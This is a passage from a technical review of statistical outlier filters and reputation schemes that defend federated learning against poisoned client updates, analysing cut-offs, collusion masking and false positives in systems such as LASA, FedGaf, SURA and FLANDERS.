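LASA (Layer-Adaptive Sparsified Model Aggregation), the system by Xu and colleagues, measures each score from the median but still divides by the ordinary standard deviation. This solves only half of the masking problem. As long as the colluders are a minority with identical, very extreme scores, the median stays among the honest clients, so the colluders' distance from the centre is the full $D$ instead of $(1-p)D$. But they still inflate the standard deviation to about $D\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. However extreme they are, their score therefore approaches

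$$\frac{D}{D\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}.$$

| Share of colluders | Limit with mean and standard deviation | Limit with median and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 3.33 |
| 20% | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 25% | 1.73 | 2.31 |
| 40% | 1.22 | 2.04 |

In the earlier example with two of ten clients at 55% accuracy, moving the centre to the median changes their score from −1.89 to −2.33. Also replacing the standard deviation with the MAD changes it to −16. Still, the right-hand column never falls below 2 while the attackers are a minority, so in a large round a cut-off of 2 or less can catch any minority of colluders if they are far enough from the other clients.

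LASA applies this score to individual layers:

1. The server sets the smallest 30% of the values in each client's update to zero.
2. For each layer, it computes the length of the client's update and the share of the remaining values that are positive.
3. It converts both numbers into median-centred scores.
4. If either score is outside its cut-off, high or low, the server leaves that client's layer out of the average. The client's other layers can still count.

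The share of positive values is a rough measure of direction. An attacker who reverses every sign turns a share of 0.6 into 0.4, which may stand out. Reversal doesn't change a share of exactly 0.5, and an attack that swaps equal numbers of positive and negative values doesn't change the share at all.

The two tests catch different attacks. On FEMNIST, Xu and colleagues tested an attack that adds large random noise to updates and one called Min-Max, which keeps a malicious update no further from any honest update than honest updates are from one another. With the length test alone, accuracy was 84.3% under the noise attack but 40.5% under Min-Max. With the direction test alone, it was 68.4% under noise and 84.3% under Min-Max. With both tests, it was about 84% under either attack. Setting small values to zero raised average accuracy over six experiments only from 86.2% to 86.3%.

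### LASA's results and its choice of cut-off

The main experiments had 25% malicious clients and eight kinds of attack. On evenly mixed CIFAR-10, LASA averaged 88.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 85.7% for SignGuard, the next-best method, and 53.1% for plain averaging. LASA's accuracy was considerably lower on uneven data. With the most uneven split, it reached 56.0% under the ByzMean attack, compared with 51.9% for SignGuard.

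ByzMean also shows what happens when the cut-off is too high. Half of the attackers shift every parameter slightly, and the other half choose updates that pull the overall average to the same point. Xu and colleagues varied the cut-off of the direction test and measured the global model's accuracy (%):

| Cut-off for direction | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 98.0 | 87.6 | 84.1 |
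| 2.0 | 97.5 | 84.0 | 77.4 |
| 3.0 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 28.3 |

This fits the limit of 2.31 for a quarter of the clients. Both halves of the group push most parameters in the same direction, so their shares of positive values are probably similar, and a cut-off of 3.0 can't exclude them all. The length test failed in the same way against random noise, where raising its cut-off from 2.0 to 4.0 lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 84.0% to 69.4%.

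Low cut-offs can reject many honest contributions when nobody attacks. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Xu and colleagues set both cut-offs to 1.0. If scores were normally distributed, each test would reject 32% of honest contributions to a layer, and two independent tests would together reject just over half. Accuracy nevertheless fell by only 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100, because the clients had evenly mixed data and the remaining contributions could stand in for the rejected ones. Xu and colleagues report a very low false-positive rate, but they measured it on another dataset, with higher cut-offs and under attack. Attackers who inflate the standard deviation can lower this rate by making honest clients' scores look less extreme.

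### Repeating the test

FedGaf, the filter by Yao and colleagues, is named after the Grubbs test, which compares the largest z-score with a critical value that grows with the sample size. At the 5% level, the one-sided critical value is 2.18 for ten values and 2.56 for twenty. FedGaf repeats the test after each removal, but it replaces the critical value with a preset coefficient $\gamma$ of 1.1 to 1.3, regardless of the number of clients.

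With a coefficient this low, repeating the test can remove many honest clients. In the earlier example of ten accuracies, one attacker is at 55 and nine honest clients are between 88 and 93. If $\gamma$ is 1.2, the first pass removes the attacker, which shrinks the standard deviation from 10.8 to 1.5. The second pass then removes the client at 88, the third removes the one at 89, and the fourth removes both clients at 90, leaving only five of the nine honest clients. A genuine Grubbs test would have stopped after removing the attacker.

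FedGaf's scores are sums of similarities or distances between models. While the global model's accuracy is 40% or less, the server removes clients whose models have unusually low similarity to the others. Above 40%, it builds two candidate models. For the first, it removes clients whose models are unusually similar to a few others, a sign of collusion. For the second, it removes clients whose models are unusually far from the rest. The clients then measure both candidates' accuracy on their own test data, and the server adopts the better one. Computing the scores requires an estimate of the number of attackers, but the number of clients removed can vary.

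Yao and colleagues tested FedGaf with 33% and 49% malicious clients, drawing 10 of 100 clients in each round. On uneven MNIST data with flipped labels, it reached 94.5% accuracy, the same as Multi-Krum but with fewer sudden drops. Accuracy without an attack was 94.8%. When attackers assigned labels at random, FedGaf reached 93.9%, while Krum and Multi-Krum stayed near 10%, which is no better than guessing. Their failure is surprising because random labels did less damage to the global model than the other attacks. It is possibly because random labels give a model little to learn, so the attackers' models barely change and stay close together, and Krum treats them as the consensus.

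The outlier test alone cannot explain why FedGaf withstood flipped labels with 49% malicious clients. At that share, about 60% of rounds include at least five attackers among the ten clients. Five attackers cannot all have z-scores above 1, so even a coefficient of 1.1 can't remove them all in one pass. The search for suspiciously similar models and the clients' votes on the candidates probably provided much of the protection. However, FedGaf became less stable at 49% against reversed updates on CIFAR-10.

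### A two-sigma test for hospitals

Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats in e-health*, describe a system called FedSecure-Chain. One of its tests computes the cosine similarity $s_i$ between each client's update and the mean update, and flags clients with

$$s_i < \mu_s - 2\sigma_s,$$

where $\mu_s$ and $\sigma_s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the similarities. The system can combine this with other tests by majority vote. It then applies a robust rule such as Krum or the median to the remaining updates and records their fingerprints on a blockchain.

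The experiments used 569 breast-tumour records, 397 of them for training, which were divided unevenly among ten clients. When 20% of clients were malicious, flipped labels lowered accuracy from 94.2% to 82%. The cosine test followed by Krum raised it to 92.8%, and the system reportedly caught 90% of malicious contributions (a recall of 0.90).

The cosine test could not have achieved that recall on its own. Two of ten clients cannot both be more than two standard deviations below the mean, so the test can flag at most one of the two attackers per round, which limits its recall to 0.5. Krum could have restored the accuracy without the test.

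The figures also may not be measurements. Alruwaili and Moulahi report averages over five runs, but they also write that they ["adopt expected detection scores"] to ensure realism, and that they adjusted the attack success rates to realistic values. The test set had only 86 records, so a single record changes accuracy by 1.2 points. They call the dataset a proof of concept and plan to use larger clinical databases. These results do not establish that a two-sigma test works in a federation of ten hospitals.

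### Calibrating the cut-off on attack-free runs

*Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* introduces SURA, a detector that uses the robust z-score with both the median and the scaled MAD. For each client, the server takes a model made mostly from that client's update and trains it for 12 steps to do worse on ten clean images. The score is the resulting increase in loss. A backdoored model tends to deteriorate more than an honest one, so SURA tests only for high scores.

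The researchers ran the system without attackers and set the cut-off at 2.03, the value that 98% of honest scores stayed below. They used this cut-off in all later tests. If the scores were normally distributed, 98% would fall below 2.05, so assuming normality would have worked almost as well here, but calibration does not depend on that assumption.

In the main test, 4 of 20 clients planted backdoors in a CIFAR-100 model, and the clients' data were very uneven. SURA rejected 95.2% of the malicious contributions and 1.65% of the honest ones (about one every four rounds), close to the intended 2%. Averaged over six attacks, the backdoor worked on 0.53% of triggered images, compared with 99.3% without a defence, and ordinary accuracy fell by 0.8 points. An ordinary z-score test with the same cut-off could not have flagged all four attackers, because four of 20 clients can't all have z-scores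 above 1.95.

The choice of score mattered at least as much as the cut-off. The researchers compared three ways of scoring the response to the damaging training, all calibrated to the same false-positive rate. Summing the loss over the 12 steps caught 42% of malicious contributions, while using only the loss after the last step caught 84%. The best version also used the last-step loss but first reset the network's running averages of its internal signals to the values shared by all clients, and caught 94%.

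The cut-off of 2.03 continued to work with other sets of ten images, giving false-positive rates between 1.4% and 2.1%. But the detector did much worse on CIFAR-10 with a different network, where the backdoors worked 26% of the time on average. The researchers kept the cut-off, the number of training steps and all other settings the same, so it's unclear how much of the decline was due to the cut-off.

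SURA also has a weakness when the MAD is zero, because it then falls back on the ordinary standard deviation and colluders can mask one another again. The MAD should rarely be zero with a continuous score such as loss.

### Comparing the cut-offs

The last two columns of the table assume a large round. The first gives the largest share of colluders that each rule can flag in full if their scores are identical and extreme enough. The second gives the share of honest clients that each rule flags when nobody attacks, assuming normally distributed scores for all systems except SURA.

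| System | Centre and scale | Cut-off | Source of the cut-off | Colluders it can flag | Honest clients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustodianFL | Mean, standard deviation | 0.5 | Tests with 40% attackers | Any minority | 31%, if the second stage runs |
| LASA | Median, standard deviation | 1.0 to 2.0 | Preset, then varied under attack | Any minority | 5% to 32% per layer and test |
| FedGaf | Mean, standard deviation | 1.1 to 1.3 | Preset | Less than 37% to 45% in one pass | 10% to 14% in the first pass |
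| FedSecure-Chain | Mean, standard deviation | 2 | Preliminary runs | Less than 20% | 2.3% |
| SURA | Median, scaled MAD | 2.03 | Attack-free runs | Any minority | 2% |

FedSecure-Chain and SURA have almost the same cut-off and false-positive rate, but only SURA can flag a colluding group of 20% or more of clients. Filters that divide by the standard deviation need a lower cut-off to flag such a group, so they remove more honest clients in rounds without an attack.

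A cut-off tuned under attack suits the share and strength of the attackers in that test, because their contributions helped determine the standard deviation. Tuning on attack-free runs instead lets the operator set the false-positive rate directly, but doesn't show how many attackers the filter will miss. It also requires clients the operator knows to be honest, which are easy to arrange in a simulation and harder to find among real participants.

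Cut-offs in MADs are comparable only if the systems scale the MAD the same way. *TinyGuard* (2026) flags clients more than 2 to 3 MADs above the median. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) tests for clients that benefit from the model without training, and one of its tests uses a cut-off of 5 MADs, chosen by a sensitivity analysis. If these systems don't multiply the MAD by 1.4826, their cut-offs correspond to about 1.3 to 2.0 standard deviations for *TinyGuard* and 3.4 for the free-rider test.

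Calibration also covers only the kinds of honest data present in the attack-free runs. *Detecting Atypical Clients in Federated Learning via Representation-Level Divergence* (2026) describes tests in which one client in ten had altered data, such as blurred, rotated or noisy images. That client's robust z-score was consistently much higher than the others', although it had trained as instructed. A hospital with a faulty scanner could get a similar score, and the score alone would not distinguish it from an attacker.

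## Judging a client by its record over many rounds

Most of the filters described so far judge a client on a single round. A server that recognises clients across rounds can also use their history. It can compare a client's score with its earlier scores to detect a sudden change, or add up the client's deviations from the other clients to detect a persistent difference too small to notice in any one round.

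### Comparing a client with its own past

Suppose a client's models have had a mean validation accuracy of 90% in past rounds, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and its latest model reaches 86%. Measured against the client's own past, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{86 - 90}{1} = -4.$$

If the other clients in the round score between 84% and 93%, a test across clients would probably not flag a score of 86%. Comparing the client with its own past scores does flag it, so this test can catch a client that an attacker takes over during training. Ali and colleagues use a z-score of this kind in the second step of their method.

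This z-score compares a client's latest score only with that client's own earlier scores, so it doesn't require an honest majority. It also has no upper limit like the 2.85 that applies when ten clients are compared with each other, because the latest score isn't included in the mean and standard deviation and so cannot inflate them.

However, the test is less reliable when a client has a short history. For normally distributed scores, the false-positive rate of a one-sided three-sigma rule rises from 0.135% to about 0.9% when the server estimates the mean and standard deviation from ten past rounds, and to 2.6% when it estimates them from five.

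Progress in training also distorts the comparison. A client whose accuracy has risen from 70% through 78%, 84% and 88% to 90% has a mean of 82% and a standard deviation of 8.1 points, so a fall back to 70% has a z-score of only −1.5. If an attack damages the global model, every honest client starts the next round from a worse model and may look suspicious compared with its own past. The server can correct for both effects by tracking the difference between each client's score and the round's median, but the test then depends again on most clients being honest.

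### Steady attackers and slow declines

A client that is malicious from the start has a consistent record. If its accuracy has averaged 80%, with a standard deviation of 1 point, another poisoned model at 80% has a z-score of zero. An upper cut-off would even flag the client if it began to train honestly and its accuracy rose.

A client can also get worse so slowly that its reference follows it down. Many systems track the past with a moving average that gives the latest score a weight of 0.1:

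$$\mu_t = 0.9\,\mu_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t.$$

If the client's accuracy falls by $d$ every round, each fall widens the gap between the new score and the average by $d$, while updating the average closes a tenth of the previous gap. The gap settles at $10d$, where these changes balance. With a fixed standard deviation $\sigma$, a steady decline of less than $0.3\sigma$ per round therefore keeps the gap below the $3\sigma$ cut-off, apart from random fluctuations. For example, if $\sigma$ is 1 point, a client can lose 0.25 points per round, or 10 points in 40 rounds, and stay within the cut-off.

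Re-estimating the standard deviation from recent rounds makes this worse, because the decline itself counts as normal variation. Once a steady decline fills a window of $m$ past rounds, the size of the next z-score is

$$\frac{(m+1)d/2}{d\sqrt{m(m+1)/12}} = \sqrt{3 + \frac{3}{m}}.$$

For a ten-round window this is 1.82, however fast the decline. A steep decline may still trigger the test in its first few rounds, while the window contains mostly normal scores. A fixed reference from early in training would also catch the slow decline, but it would flag any lasting change in an honest client's data.

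### Adding up small deviations

A steady attacker is easier to find by comparing it with other clients over many rounds. Let $z_t$ be a client's z-score within round $t$. If an honest client's scores are independent between rounds, averaging over $m$ rounds divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{m}$. Dividing the average by this smaller standard deviation gives a combined score of

$$Z_m = \sqrt{m}\;\bar{z} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{t=1}^{m} z_t.$$

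A constant offset of half a standard deviation produces an expected combined score of $0.5\sqrt{m}$ after $m$ rounds, which reaches the threshold of 3 after 36 rounds. An offset of one standard deviation takes 9 rounds, and an offset of a quarter takes 144. Because of random variation, only about half of such clients will have reached the threshold by then, and all of them will have contributed to the model until that point.

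Combining a client's scores over several rounds also helps with masking. A single attacker among ten clients can score no lower than −2.85 in one round, but two rounds at that limit give a combined score of −4.0. Colluders who make up 20% of a large round can each reach only −2 per round, which combines to −3.5 over three rounds. This works only if the same clients attack repeatedly and the server can identify them from round to round.

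The calculation assumes that honest deviations average out over many rounds. An honest client with unusual data may deviate in the same way every round, in which case more rounds make the client look more suspicious.

### Testing every client in every round

Repeated testing gives honest clients more chances to be unlucky. Over 100 rounds, about 13% of them cross a one-sided three-sigma line at least once:

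$$1 - (1 - 0.00135)^{100} \approx 0.13.$$

With ten honest clients, the chance that at least one crosses the threshold is about 74%. This does little harm if a flag removes only that round's contribution, but a server that permanently bans clients after one flag would lose honest participants throughout training.

Requiring several flags reduces the risk. The table compares three one-sided rules over ten rounds, assuming scores are independent and normally distributed. A steady attacker's score is offset by two standard deviations in every round, while an occasional attacker's score is offset by five in one round and the attacker behaves honestly in the rest.

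| Rule | Honest clients caught | Steady attackers caught | Occasional attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flag at three sigma | 1.3% | 82% | 98% |
| Three flags at two sigma | 0.1% | 95% | 2% |
| Ten-round combined score beyond 3 | 0.1% | Over 99.9% | 8% |

The rules that use a client's whole record produce fewer false positives and work better against steady attackers, but they nearly always miss clients that attack only occasionally. It therefore makes sense to keep a single-round filter to remove contributions and use the record to decide which clients to ban.

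### Adaptive Federated Averaging

Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, combine the two in this way. Each round, their server filters the updates:

1. It averages the clients' models, weighting each by its number of examples and its client's reputation.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each model and this average.
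3. If the mean similarity is below the median, it rejects models more than $\xi$ standard deviations below the median. Otherwise it rejects those more than $\xi$ above.
4. It recomputes the average without the rejected models, raises $\xi$ from its initial 2 by 0.5, and repeats the test until it rejects nothing more.

High similarity can indicate an attack because a client that sends enormous parameters dominates the average, so its similarity is close to 1 while the honest clients' similarities are lower. The test uses the same kind of median-centred score as LASA, so if 30% of the clients in a large round collude, their scores cannot exceed about 2.18, which is barely above the first cut-off.

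The server then updates each client's reputation. After $g$ accepted and $b$ rejected updates, the reputation is

$$p = \frac{3 + g}{6 + g + b}.$$

This is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes the server's uncertainty about how often the client sends good updates. The threes act as three imaginary acceptances and three imaginary rejections, so a new client starts at 0.5. The server permanently blocks a client when the distribution gives a probability above 95% that its rate of good updates is below one half. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that blocking a client takes at least five rejections, but their formula gives a probability of 94.5% after five and 96.7% after six.

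In the experiments, 30% of clients were bad and all clients had equal shares of the data. The bad clients added large random numbers to the model, relabelled all their examples as class 0, or trained on noisy inputs. The table gives the percentage of bad clients blocked, with the average number of rounds this took in brackets:

| Dataset and number of clients | Random updates | False labels | Noisy inputs |
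|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.7) | 100% (5.0) |
| MNIST, 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (5.0) | 100% (9.2) |
| CIFAR-10, 10 | 100% (5.0) | 90% (8.0) | 20% (32.7) |
| CIFAR-10, 100 | 100% (5.0) | 100% (13.1) | 2.7% (84.1) |

The filter missed most of the noisy clients on CIFAR-10, but they did no measurable harm. Plain averaging over ten clients had an error rate of 30.0% with the noisy clients and 30.1% without them. False labels did more harm, raising the error of plain averaging on MNIST with ten clients from 2.6% to 8.5%, while the adaptive method stayed at 3.0%.

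Blocking also reduces communication, since the server stops sending models to blocked clients, but a wrongly blocked client can never improve its record. Muñoz-González and colleagues did not test backdoors or other subtle attacks and acknowledge that their method may be vulnerable to them.

### Reputations that fade and recover

In this scheme, a rejection in round 1 counts as much as one in round 100. Other systems give recent behaviour more weight. Anley, Genovese and colleagues, in *FLIFRA*, update the reputation $R$ as a moving average:

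$$R_{t+1} = \alpha R_t + (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{d_t}{d_{\max}}\right),$$

where $d_t$ is the client's distance from the parameter-by-parameter median of all updates and $d_{\max}$ is the largest such distance in the round. Reputation determines the client's weight, and a client below a threshold gets a weight of zero. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and a threshold of 0.5, a client with a perfect reputation that suddenly sends the most distant update every round contributes to six more rounds before it loses its weight.

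Dividing by the largest distance has two drawbacks. The most distant client always gets a score of zero for the round, even if every client is honest. And one client with an enormous update pushes all the other scores close to 1, including those of subtler attackers.

*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) judges whole rounds instead of scoring individual updates. Clients start with a reputation of 1. If the global model's error rises too much, the server multiplies the reputation of every client in the round by a penalty factor, and after a good round it multiplies them by a factor slightly above 1. It then selects clients with low reputations less often. Honest clients that share a round with an attacker lose reputation for a while, but attackers keep appearing in bad rounds. However, if all ten hospitals in a federation take part in every round, their reputations rise and fall together,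 so the server can't use them to identify an attacker.

*FLARE* (2025) uses reputation to sort clients into trusted, suspicious and untrusted groups, which it includes fully, partially or not at all. An honest client that has a few bad rounds therefore loses some influence but is not immediately excluded.

### Predicting the next update

A score such as accuracy discards most of the information in an update. Two systems instead predict a client's update from earlier rounds and measure the prediction error.

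Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *FLDetector*, use the fact that a client's gradient should change in a predictable way when the global model changes. If $g_{t-1}$ is its previous gradient and $w_t - w_{t-1}$ is the change in the global model, the prediction is

$$\hat{g}_t = g_{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the gradient varies with the parameters. Computing $H$ exactly is too expensive, so the server approximates it from past rounds and uses the same approximation for all clients. The suspicion score is the normalised prediction error averaged over several rounds. Zhang and colleagues report accurate detection of several model-poisoning attacks.

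Suppose a model has one parameter and $H = 2$, an honest client's gradient was 2, and the parameter has since moved from 1.0 to 0.8. The server predicts a gradient of 2 − 0.4 = 1.6, so if the client sends −5, the error is large. Now suppose a client trains normally on false labels, and its gradient was −4. The server predicts −4.4, and the client sends exactly that if the false data have the same curvature. Consistent data poisoning can therefore pass as honest training, just as a steady low accuracy does.

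Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, introduced FLANDERS, which forecasts all clients' models together. The server arranges the models in a matrix $\Theta_t$ with one column per client and predicts

$$\hat{\Theta}_t = A\,\Theta_{t-1}\,B.$$

The matrix $A$ combines parameters, and the matrix $B$ combines clients. The server fits both to recent rounds using only 500 randomly chosen parameters, because a model with a million parameters would need an $A$ with a trillion entries. A client's score is the squared distance between its forecast model and its actual model, and the server keeps the $k$ clients with the lowest scores.

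If a client did not take part in the previous round, FLANDERS instead uses the distance between that client's model and the global model. When FLANDERS flags a model, it replaces it in the history with an earlier one from the same client or with the global model. Without this replacement, a second poisoned model would look like a normal continuation of the first, and a return to honest training would look like an anomaly.

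### What the prediction tests found

A later journal version, *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, compares FLANDERS with FLDetector. The experiments used 100 clients with uneven data. The table gives results on MNIST with 20% malicious clients:

| Attack | Attackers found by FLDetector | Attackers found by FLANDERS | Accuracy without a filter | Accuracy with FLANDERS |
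|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 20% | 100% | 18% | 86% |
| A Little Is Enough | 22% | 100% | 12% | 83% |
| Optimised (OPT) | 20% | 13% | 63% | 62% |
| Min-Max | 19% | 100% | 34% | 85% |

The attacks A Little Is Enough and OPT both search for changes that shift the average as far as possible while still passing a robust rule. FLANDERS did worse than chance against OPT, probably because the poisoned models stayed close to their forecasts. In a related test with 30% attackers, the average score under OPT was 0.64 for malicious models and 0.54 for honest ones. Under a random noise attack, the averages were 211 for malicious models and 1.2 for honest ones.

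FLDetector did no better than random guessing, but the test made it hard to do better. The attacker chose a new random set of clients to corrupt each round, so a client's earlier behaviour could not show whether it was malicious now. Gabrielli and colleagues argue that this is more realistic because an attacker can compromise a client at any time, but it seems less realistic that most compromised clients would become honest again a round later. The comparison shows that averaging suspicion over rounds fails when the set of malicious clients keeps changing, but it is weak evidence about how well averaging works against a fixed set.

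When 80% of clients were malicious, FLANDERS flagged all of them under all four attacks, which no filter that relies on an honest majority could do. However, precision (the share of flagged clients that were malicious) equalled recall (the share of malicious clients flagged) in every test. This happens only if the filter flags exactly as many clients as are malicious, so the experiments evidently set $k$ to the true number of honest clients. Gabrielli and colleagues say FLANDERS does not require the number of attackers, but an operator would have to guess $k$ or choose a cut-off for the scores.

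The method also needs a sound history to start from. Gabrielli and colleagues recommend a robust rule such as Krum for the first round, when no forecast exists, but such rules also fail if 80% of clients are malicious from the beginning.

An attacker who knows the method can submit the forecast itself, which has a low score but performs worse than a properly trained model. When the attacker knew which parameters the server checked, accuracy on MNIST was 65% with FLANDERS and 78% with plain averaging alone. The filter kept the forged models and rejected honest ones. When the attacker had to guess the parameters, accuracy with FLANDERS was only 1 to 2 points lower than with plain averaging alone, so the server should keep its choice secret and probably change it often.

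### When the attack happens

Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp (2025), in *Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning*, varied the timing of attacks on MNIST. Training lasted ten rounds, and 25% of clients attacked in all rounds, in the middle three or in the last three. They either flipped labels or sent updates that pulled the model towards random parameters. The table shows final accuracy (%) without a filter:

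| Attack and model | No attack | All rounds | Middle rounds | Last rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels, logistic regression | 86.8 | 61.9 | 85.3 | 74.5 |
| Flipped labels, convolutional network | 94.5 | 88.1 | 93.9 | 75.6 |
| Altered updates, simple neural network | 94.6 | 71.3 | 83.9 | 70.6 |
| Altered updates, convolutional network | 94.5 | 9.8 | 11.5 | 9.5 |

Mapakshi and colleagues conclude that models can recover from earlier attacks. A few honest rounds did repair nearly all the damage from flipped labels, but with altered updates the convolutional network stayed near the 10% accuracy expected from guessing. The study also didn't test an attack that happened only at the beginning. In *DeFL*, Yan, Wang and colleagues base a defence on the idea that training has critical periods in which small errors do lasting damage, so early attacks may matter more than these results suggest.

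The study also reports accuracy with an outlier detector, but those figures are doubtful because separate experiments would be unlikely to give such similar results across models. Under altered updates, all five models finished at almost exactly 86% of their attack-free accuracy when the attack lasted throughout training, 98% when it came in the middle and 88% when it came at the end.

A rule that blocks a client after six rejections can't stop an attack that begins in the last three rounds. Either the single-round filter has to reject the poisoned updates, or the operator has to notice the drop in accuracy and return to an earlier model.

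Going back is harder when the attack is subtle and its starting point is unknown. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that detection methods need several updates to identify attackers, and by then the global model is often already poisoned. Their server keeps all past models and updates. After identifying the attackers, it repeats training without them, mostly estimating the remaining clients' updates from the stored ones. In one MNIST test, this reduced a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 1% and saved clients 88% of the work of retraining from scratch. But with 100 clients, 2,000 rounds and a model of one million four-byte parameters, the stored updates take up 800 gigabytes.

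### Clean records, new identities and one-time clients

*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that an attacker can behave well to gain trust and attack later. Under Adaptive Federated Averaging, a client with 50 accepted updates has a reputation of 0.95, so its next accepted update counts for almost twice as much as a newcomer's. The server would block it only after about 69 consecutive rejections. The single-round test still applies to every update, which limits the damage from obvious attacks, but a system that exempted trusted clients from the test would lose this protection. If older rounds count for less, a client's reputation responds faster to an attack, but the attacker can also repair its record sooner.

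A blocked attacker can also return under a new name. This is harder for a hospital than for a phone user, who may need only a new account. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, a newcomer starts with the highest possible reputation, so a new identity erases every penalty. Giving newcomers little weight at first makes returning less attractive, but it also reduces the influence of honest clients that have just joined. FoolsGold, an earlier method described in *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, reduces the influence of clients whose updates resemble one another, because fake clients run by one operator usually share a goal. Cao and colleagues mention network addresses, network behaviour and social connections as other ways to recognise fake clients.

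In systems with millions of phones, most clients have almost no record. If the server draws 1,000 of 10 million phones in each of 2,000 rounds, a phone takes part 0.2 times on average, and fewer than 2% take part more than once. At that rate, collecting 36 scores from a typical phone would take 360,000 rounds. Gabrielli and colleagues acknowledge that with so little history, FLANDERS would mostly measure distance from the global model, which any single-round filter can do.

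## Honest clients removed by mistake

Every outlier filter relies on honest clients resembling one another. With non-IID data they often don't, so the filter removes honest clients, sometimes the same ones in every round.

### How uneven data resembles an attack

Suppose the server tests each client's model on equal numbers of all ten digits. An honest client with only 3s and 8s may return a model that recognises just those two, so its accuracy is about 20%. An attacker that trains its model to misread every 4 as a 7 lowers the model's accuracy by only about ten percentage points, so an accuracy filter would remove the honest client first.

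Filtering by distance can also remove honest clients. *GuardFed* (2025) notes that statistical defences rely on honest updates being similar, which is true of IID data but not of non-IID data.

The size of a client's dataset doesn't reliably predict which honest clients will be far from the rest. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) measured each hospital's influence on the combined model, using real hospital data and robust rules such as the parameter-by-parameter median. Among four hospitals with heart-disease records, the smallest, with 30 training patients, sent the most distant updates, and unweighted robust rules gave it 49% to 66% of an equal share of influence. Among six centres with skin images, the larger ones tended to send the more distant updates. The largest held 53% of the training images, but the median gave it less than half of an equal share of influence.

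Some systems enlarge the updates of unusual clients on purpose. In q-fair federated learning, each client multiplies its update by a power of its loss, so that clients for whom the model performs poorly have more influence. *FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter that rejects large updates in such a system. Across four datasets, the filter rejected 22% to 36% of the honest contributions in the top fifth by loss, and up to 92% under the worst of seven attacks.

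### An honest client at 85%

In the earlier example of ten accuracies, replace the malicious client at 55% with an honest one at 85%:

85, 88, 89, 90, 90, 91, 91, 92, 92, 93

The quartiles stay the same, so the lower fence is still at 85.5 and the filter removes the honest client for falling half a point below it. The client's robust z-score is about −2.5 and its ordinary z-score is −2.2, so both tests would keep it at a cut-off of three and remove it at a cut-off of two. In a round of ten, the ordinary z-score test cannot remove any client at a cut-off of three, so keeping this one is not evidence in favour of that test.

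The result also depends on the software. With Tukey's own quartile convention, the lower fence is at 84.5 and the client stays.

### Testing many layers

A filter that tests every layer separately, as ARFED does, gives each honest client many chances to fail. If a client fails each test with a probability of 0.7% and the layers are independent, the share of honest clients that fail at least one of 20 tests is

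$$1 - (1 - 0.007)^{20} \approx 13\%.$$

For the eight layers of ARFED's CIFAR-10 model, the same calculation gives 5.5%. In a round of ten clients, fences based on interpolated quartiles flag about 4.2% of normally distributed values, so a test of 20 independent layers would flag 58% of honest clients on at least one layer.

Real layers are not independent. A client that moves far in one layer probably moves far in others too, so its failures overlap and the total should be lower. Isik-Polat and colleagues report that the share of clients ARFED excluded was close to the actual share of attackers. This suggests that false positives did not accumulate across layers, although similar shares don't prove that the excluded clients were the attackers.

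An operator can compensate by widening the fences. To keep the overall rate at 0.7% over 20 independent layers, each layer's rate must be about 0.035%. In a large round with normally distributed scores, this requires a multiplier of about 2.15 instead of 1.5.

Another option is to repeat the test and act only on clients that fail often. *Automating aggregation strategy selection in federated learning* (2026) describes a system that does this after the second round of training. When the clients' labels or features were uneven but no client was a true outlier, the test flagged each client in at most two of five runs. Like keeping a record over many rounds, repeating the test doesn't help an honest client whose data are always unusual.

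### When attackers are rare

Most of the clients a filter flags can be honest, even when its error rates are low. Suppose 2 of 100 clients are malicious, and the filter flags 90% of malicious clients and 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 malicious clients and 0.05 × 98 = 4.9 honest ones, so almost three-quarters of the clients it removes are honest.

The table applies the same error rates to other numbers of attackers:

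| Malicious clients among 100 | Attackers flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 27% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 4.5 | 67% |
| 20 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 82% |

In most published tests, 10% to 40% of clients are malicious. In a deployment with few attackers, a much smaller share of flags would be correct than in these tests. With two attackers among 100 clients, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8% for even half of the flags to be correct.

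These mistakes cost most if the server bans flagged clients or if the filter removes the same honest ones in every round.

### ARFED's cost without an attack

Isik-Polat and colleagues also ran ARFED with no attackers. The table gives the global model's accuracy (%) on non-IID data, as the lowest and highest values over the last ten rounds:

| Dataset | Plain averaging | ARFED |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 96.4–96.6 | 96.2–96.4 |
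| MNIST, convolutional network | 98.8 | 98.7–98.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.8–87.4 | 82.4–84.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.5–77.6 | 77.8–77.9 |

When nobody attacked, ARFED lost three to four points on Fashion-MNIST with uneven data, although Isik-Polat and colleagues conclude that it causes no significant loss without an attack. Their conclusion does hold for MNIST and CIFAR-10. ARFED lost nothing on Fashion-MNIST with IID data, so the uneven data must be part of the cause.

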